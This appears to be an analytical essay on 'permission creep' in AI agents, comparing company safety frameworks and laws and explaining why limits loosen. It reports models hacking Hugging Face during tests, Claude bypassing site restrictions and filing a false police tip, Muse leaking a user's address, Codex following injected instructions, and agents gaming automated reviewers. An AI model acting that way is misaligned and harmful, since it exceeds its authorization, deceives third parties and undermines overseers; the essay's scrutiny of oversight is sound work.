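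The law leaves companies much of the decision about when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, but large developers must explain how they decide. OpenAI's governance framework is its official response to this law, but it gives detailed criteria for updating reports only for models that are "subject to the EU AI Act". It includes no separate test for California, so readers can't tell which modifications OpenAI would consider substantial under the state's law.

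Company policies and laws share a focus on models and catastrophes because they have a common origin. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company safety frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Companies wrote the early frameworks to determine when a model becomes too dangerous to release without stronger protections. They did not focus on products that become riskier as companies add one convenient feature after another.

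### Who can stop a release

| Rule | Who judges whether the change needs review | Who can stop the release | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The Safety Advisory Group, if the case is unclear | The chief executive or a delegate. The board can reverse their decision. | Test results and reasons for "major deployments", possibly redacted |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A Risk Report every three to six months, possibly redacted |
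| EU AI Act and code of practice | The company | The company before release, and the Commission afterwards | Summaries where they help to assess or reduce the risk. The full report goes to the AI Office. |
| California's SB 53 | The company | The company. The state can seek fines if it breaks the law. | A transparency report for a new or substantially modified model |

The Safety Advisory Group can recommend stronger safeguards or more testing, but OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without it. In OpenAI's words, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms. The board's safety committee can demand reports, but a board is unlikely to hear about a network setting unless someone inside the company considers it important.

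It is also unclear who does the detailed work behind these reviews. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. The formal rules could stay the same in either case, but the quality of a review depends on who has time to carry it out.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published shortly after the 2025 revision, raises a more basic objection. It approves of the new structure but argues that OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair, because OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk and its own leaders decide what is sufficient. A permission could therefore get a full review without meeting any standard that outsiders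 could check.

At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the directors, learn about a Risk Report after the executives approve it. They must approve it themselves only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The trust can ask for an outside review. Otherwise, Anthropic must commission one only when a report both covers models that can largely automate AI research and omits important information from its public version.

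GovAI explains that Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. The February 2026 version is less firm. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following those recommendations alone. The company still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it.

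These policies can also change in small steps. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. In April it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. In July it stopped promising a fully unredacted Risk Report to every regular-clearance employee and instead promised one to at least 200 employees. The same revision tightened another rule by requiring Anthropic to disclose when it had redacted a public report.

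Anthropic's policy changes are easy to follow, unlike changes to most product permissions. The company keeps a dated list of revisions and, for most of the recent ones, provides marked-up copies showing which words changed (Anthropic, 2026). A similar record of what Claude and its tools are allowed to do would make permission creep much easier to spot, including for the company's own reviewers.

### What developers publish about their agents

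OpenAI and Anthropic disclose more about their agents than most developers do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), examined public information about 30 widely used agents. It found no internal safety test results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

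An agent needs its own evaluation because many of its risks come from its tools. A model may reliably refuse to write malware and still follow an instruction hidden in a web page, which testing it in a chat window would miss. For most of the agents in the index, outsiders have no published baseline for judging a later relaxation of restrictions.

Even when a developer publishes a system card at launch, the card can become outdated. Codex was among the four best-documented agents, yet a year after it gained internet access, the web version of its launch card still described it as offline. The index recorded whether developers had published safety information, but tracing permission creep also requires knowing whether that information still matches the product.

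### Models that reached outside systems during tests

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved internet access. They happened while companies were testing their models, so they provide little direct evidence about whether a released product should have a particular tool. But they show how companies review permissions after something goes badly wrong.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quotes Altman describing "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". Tests can be more dangerous than normal use because developers want to find the most a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, calls for testing versions that rarely refuse dangerous requests, while a released product would normally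 have more safeguards.

OpenAI responded by immediately pausing work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026). It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each kind of work separately before deciding whether it could resume. A month after the disclosure, many jobs involving its new model, Astra, were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

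OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for model-written code, and it designed the network so that breaking into one part should not be enough to reach the internet. It also reduced "standing privileges", meaning access that stays in place when nobody is using it. Before the incident, OpenAI had not monitored every test and training run that used tools. It now requires monitoring for such runs with its more capable models, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert.

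This is much closer to a full review of permissions than anything OpenAI has published about its products. People had to justify restoring access they had before and consider how the parts of the system worked together. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" as a result, and it estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers.

OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, partly because it had early evidence that Astra could reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first of its kind, and announced stronger safeguards. So the framework can affect what OpenAI does when a model becomes more capable, but there is no comparable public example of it delaying a new tool for an existing model.

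OpenAI's products continued to gain permissions. On August 25, a week after OpenAI described its restrictions on research, ChatGPT Work became able to stay signed in to users' accounts. The two decisions may be consistent, since a model being tested for hacking poses different risks from an assistant comparing electricity plans. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages with their own safeguards. Still, the timing shows that tighter restrictions in one part of a company need not have much effect on another.

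Anthropic had a similar experience in October. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Claude submitted real forms on websites and worked around the sites' restrictions, both in tests and while staff were using it. In one case, Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported that month in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* Anthropic cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations, but not for customers. Less than two weeks later, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps.

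Anthropic's suspension is a simple and effective way to stop tests from affecting real websites. But an agent tested only on imitation websites may behave differently on real ones, and its users could be the first to find out. The company will need either very realistic imitations or a safe way to restore some access to real websites.

European regulators have taken an interest in these incidents. According to Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of December 4, 2026, the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*).

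Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", so the Commission could argue that the Act applies when a test reaches a real company's servers. A ruling on that point would clarify how developers must contain their experiments, but not whether a company has to reassess a model already on sale when it gives that model a new tool.

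## Why the limits loosen: three explanations compared

Company policies and laws seldom require a review when a product gains a tool, but that doesn't explain why companies keep loosening limits. One explanation is that organisations get used to a risk when nothing goes wrong. AI developers say they start with strict limits and relax them as they learn from use. Others blame competition, because a company that keeps an unpopular limit may lose customers to one that drops it. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same release, so the useful evidence is what only one of them predicts.

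### Getting used to risk

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, had warned that cold could affect the O-rings, the rubber seals between the boosters' segments, and advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and it was 36°F at liftoff.

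In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the cause of the disaster to the years before the launch. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she expected to find managers breaking rules, but found from the records that NASA had a clear decision procedure and consistently followed it. Engineers could examine the O-rings only after a flight. When they found a problem, they looked for the cause and fixed it, for example by adding heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle kept returning safely. NASA came to treat the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk, and the engineers who wanted to stop the last launch didn't have enough data to change the managers' minds.

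Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way each uneventful departure from a standard makes the next one easier to accept. Vaughan also found that knowledge was scattered among groups that did not share it. Permission creep similarly gets past teams that each review only their own change.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in a December 2025 essay, which Willison quotes and endorses in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). Rehberger argues that companies let models take consequential actions even though models will not reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies become less careful and "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison had similarly worried about whether anyone would care about prompt injection before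 it caused large, well-publicised losses.

A clean record can be weak evidence that an agent is safe. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, Codex followed injected instructions 2% of the time. At that rate, an agent facing 30 separate attacks would have about a 55% chance of resisting them all. NASA's engineers could inspect the seals after each flight, but an agent may leak data without leaving any visible sign.

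One objection is that this explanation fits too many cases, since any relaxation looks like normalized deviance if an accident follows and like good judgement otherwise. OpenAI had also described some of ChatGPT agent's limits as provisional from the start, so lifting them hardly departed from its own standard. But NASA followed its procedures too, and a decision that follows procedure can still rest on the wrong evidence. Normalization is the better explanation when a company cites growing use or a lack of complaints to justify loosening a limit, or when it responds to a bad result by deciding it is acceptable.

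OpenAI's account of Auto-review, the automated reviewer in Codex, contains both kinds of evidence. Trębacz and colleagues report that most of the Codex desktop app's work inside OpenAI, measured in tokens, ran under Auto-review, and that its growing share gave them "increasing confidence in making it available more broadly". Popularity with staff shows that the reviewer seldom gets in the way, but it is weak evidence of how much the reviewer misses. But they had also tested it on dangerous actions before OpenAI's staff began using it, which is stronger evidence than an absence of reported problems.

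### Learning from use

Iterative deployment means releasing a product early, watching how people use it and improving it in steps. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, Altman warned against using it for high-stakes tasks "until we have a chance to study and improve it in the wild" (PC Gamer, *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT agent*). OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told Sherwood News that the company would add improvements "iteratively" and that, for now, the agent was trained to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking (*OpenAI's new agent is here to help you buy tuxedos*). Trębacz and colleagues also expect good oversight of agents to need repeated real-world use, attacks by testers and outside criticism.

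The case for this approach is fairly strong, because some facts about a product emerge only once people use it. Anthropic could not have learned from lab tests that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions would start with the prompts off. A limit that many users switch off may also protect them less than a looser one they leave on.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 and argued that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Its evidence is the length of the longest turns in Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump with each release. Anthropic infers that existing models could already have worked for longer. It also cites an estimate by METR,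 an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures aren't directly comparable, since METR's is the time a human would need.

Both figures concern how much work a model can do, but whether to grant a permission also depends on what happens when the model fails or somebody attacks it. Anthropic has some evidence about harm from 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, which it classified using Claude. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions, some of which may have been simulations. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. The 0.8% figure therefore mostly describes agents with limits and can't show how they would behave without them.

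The smooth rise in working time also fits the normalization of deviance. Users who have had fifty uneventful sessions may let the next one run longer, whether or not the model is reliable enough to justify it. To distinguish this from justified trust, Anthropic would have to show that users' trust grew most on the kinds of task where Claude made the fewest serious mistakes.

Anthropic uses this research to argue against laws that would require a person to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and step in. That is reasonable given how often people approved planted dangerous commands in Anthropic's later study, but the argument only addresses approval requirements, not whether an agent should have internet access or a user's passwords.

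A sceptic could say that "learning" describes any relaxation a company wanted to make anyway. Dots, OpenAI's always-on assistants, are an awkward case for the learning explanation. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Altman gave two reasons for restricting them to more expensive plans at first: they needed a lot of computing power, and a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people used them. When OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers in December, it credited improvements in efficiency. This is a sensible business reason, but it is a lesson about cost, and OpenAI didn't point to any safety finding that had made the wider release acceptable.

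Companies can reply that they learn much that they don't publish, and that they have sometimes reversed course, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's first browser. They have also added safeguards while relaxing limits. To settle the matter, a company would need to have announced a target before it had the results, and to have kept the limit in at least one case where a product missed the target. Makers of medical software have to set such targets in their change plans. No developer of a general-purpose agent is known to have published one for a permission.

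### What a rival can do to a limit

The competition argument doesn't require anybody to be careless. Suppose two firms sell similar agents, and both ask for approval before every purchase. There are 100 customers, each worth one point, and the firms share them equally as long as their products have the same limits. If only one firm drops the approval step, 30 of the other firm's customers switch to it. A firm that drops the step loses 10 points through refunds, lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

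This table is an illustration with invented numbers:

| | Firm B keeps the limit | Firm B drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps the limit | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 20, B gets 70 |
| Firm A drops the limit | A gets 70, B gets 20 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by dropping the limit whether B keeps it (70 against 50) or drops it (40 against 20). B faces the same choice, so both drop the limit and end up with 40 each, although they would have had 50 each if both had kept it.

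A firm gains by dropping the limit only if the new customers add more points than the accidents take away. If 5 customers would switch instead of 30, and only one firm dropped the limit, that firm would get 45 points, less than the 50 it started with, so both firms would keep the approval step. The table includes harm to people who aren't customers only if the firm has to pay for it, so weak liability makes dropping the limit more attractive.

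The table also holds only if customers gain nothing overall when both firms drop the limit. If the looser product were useful enough to bring each firm another 15 points of business, both would end up with 55, and neither would be worse off than if both had kept the limit. Competition would then be pushing companies to remove something customers dislike, as it normally does.

Good evidence that competition loosened a real limit would be the number of customers who left because of that limit, or an internal message in which managers brought a release forward or skipped a test because of a rival. Companies seldom publish either, so outsiders can usually see only the release dates.

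### Auto mode and Auto-review

Anthropic released auto mode in Claude Code on March 24, 2026, and OpenAI announced Auto-review 30 days later. The two features do much the same job, but their similarity and timing are not enough to show that OpenAI copied Anthropic.

OpenAI's public code is evidence against the idea that it was reacting to Anthropic. Cunningham (2026), in *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, records changes to an experimental feature called "Automatic approval review", which was already in Codex by March 9, 15 days before Anthropic launched auto mode. The dates alone could equally suggest that Anthropic was reacting to OpenAI. More likely, both companies had been working on the idea for some time.

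Both companies also had the same reason to loosen their limits, because users were tempted to switch to an even looser setting in the same product. Anthropic presented auto mode as a "middle path" for developers who wanted to leave a long task running, and warned of the damage that skipping all checks could do. Trębacz and colleagues describe frustrated users switching to Full Access, which removes the sandbox and the prompts. A company with no competitors would still have had users tempted by its own looser settings.

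When companies release products this often, a company may also loosen a limit soon after a rival's launch by coincidence. If it loosened some limit at random about once a month, there would be roughly a 63% chance that it did so at least once in the 30 days after any given launch by a rival. Someone looking back for a response to that launch would usually find a change that looked like one.

Competition could still have affected when OpenAI took the feature out of its experimental stage, or how much it tested the feature first, since the dates don't rule out either.

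### Muse and dots

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for adults in the US, on September 8, 2026. People can message it in its own app or on WhatsApp (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). It can send email, book travel, open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. Meta's *Introducing Muse* says each agent runs on a dedicated secure computer. A separate agent, Sentinel, helps check that Muse doesn't do anything online that the user hasn't approved (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*).

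OpenAI launched dots 21 days later, by which time Meta's Muse had gone viral. *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) called them "an answer to Meta's Muse", and *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) described them similarly. These are journalists' descriptions, and there is better evidence in The Information's *OpenAI Develops Features to Counter Grok Bot, Mulls Response to Meta’s Muse*, which reported before the launch that OpenAI was considering how to respond.

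This is a stronger case for competition than auto mode and Auto-review, but it mainly concerns the timing and marketing. OpenAI almost certainly did not design dots in three weeks. Its agent team had been discussing such agents since 2025, business customers had got similar ones in April 2026, and the company presented dots at its developer conference, the kind of event that companies plan months ahead.

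The two companies also sought somewhat different customers. Fried reports that Meta offered Muse to its very large general audience, while OpenAI began with high-end subscribers, mostly developers. In terms of the payoff table, fewer people should therefore have been ready to switch. The audiences have since become more similar, because Meta connected Muse to tools for small businesses on the day dots launched and OpenAI later opened dots to its $20 plan.

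OpenAI kept some limits rather than dropping them all to match a rival. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that dots doing unrequested background research have only read-only tools, so they can't send messages or control a browser. Less than a day before announcing dots, OpenAI had also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which the company had to balance against unauthorised actions.

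The delay is good evidence against the simplest version of the competition argument, in which a company under pressure releases whatever it has. It is weaker evidence about permissions, because a company can be cautious about a new model while giving an existing one more access, and OpenAI went ahead with dots on the older GPT-6 Astra.

Muse also shows that looser limits can hurt a product's maker. According to TechSpot, Muse gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited them over, and Amazon blocked it from shopping. If enough customers care about such incidents, competition can favour the stricter product. Meta evidently thought safety would help sell Muse, since it stressed safety and privacy at launch. But customers can compare what two agents do much more easily than how often each one leaks data, so the pressure to add features is probably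 stronger than the pressure to keep limits.

A clearer test would compare limits across products. If competition is the main cause, a limit should last longest where no rival offers a looser version, and should loosen soon after one does, regardless of safety test results. In August 2026, Anthropic's sandbox in Claude still had far less internet access than the one in ChatGPT Work. That difference doesn't fit a simple competition explanation, but a single observation isn't enough to tell how long such a gap will last.

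### Authority that depends on current evidence

Some researchers want to replace one-way loosening with a rule that lets an agent's authority rise or fall with the evidence, up to a fixed ceiling. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) starts from the problem that a user approves an agent as it is on one day, but the approval stays in force as the agent gains memories, tools and new tasks.

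In this model, a user who approves an agent sets a ceiling, which is the full set of effects the agent may ever have under that approval. Within the ceiling, the agent's active authority can shrink at any time but can grow only if specified evidence supports it. The approval also lists the kinds of change to the agent after which it remains valid. If the agent changes in any other way, such as switching to a different company's model, the approval is suspended even if the agent asks for nothing new.

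Suppose the ceiling for a coding agent is to read files, edit them and upload changes to a test server. The agent starts with reading only. After it passes an independent test, it requests permission to read, edit and release software to customers. The system grants whatever is in both the request and the ceiling:

active authority = requested authority ∩ ceiling

The agent is now allowed to read and edit, but it can't release anything to customers, however many tests it passes, unless the user raises the limit on its permissions.

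Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent in such a system can't exceed what users have authorised, provided that a monitor outside its control checks every protected action and that each request covers everything the action will do. The second condition is hard to meet when an agent asks to run a script, because the request doesn't list the script's effects.

The model addresses Rehberger's complaint. A good record can justify using more of the authority below the ceiling, but Zhang and Zhang argue that neither competence nor past success shows that an agent can resist prompt injection. They also warn against relying on evidence the agent produces, such as tests it wrote and then passed. The model offers less protection against competition, because it restrains the agent and not the company. A developer trying to keep up with a rival could suggest a higher ceiling to every new user, and many would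 accept it without reading.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) focuses more on reducing authority when conditions change. In one example, a trading agent has permission to trade on its own because it performed well in calm markets. When prices swing violently, that evidence no longer applies, so the system lowers the agent's limits or makes it ask a person, although the agent hasn't changed. If an order approved under the old limits is still waiting in a queue, the system rejects it. Shajari tested the design on scripted scenarios with a simulated broker and doesn't claim that it would work in other fields.

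No AI product is known to use either system, though some have small parts of one. Codex stops a run after its automated reviewer has refused repeated requests, partly to keep the agent from trying to game the reviewer. Claude Code returns to approval prompts after repeated blocks, which also reduces the agent's authority in response to new evidence, but the user can restore it with a single click.
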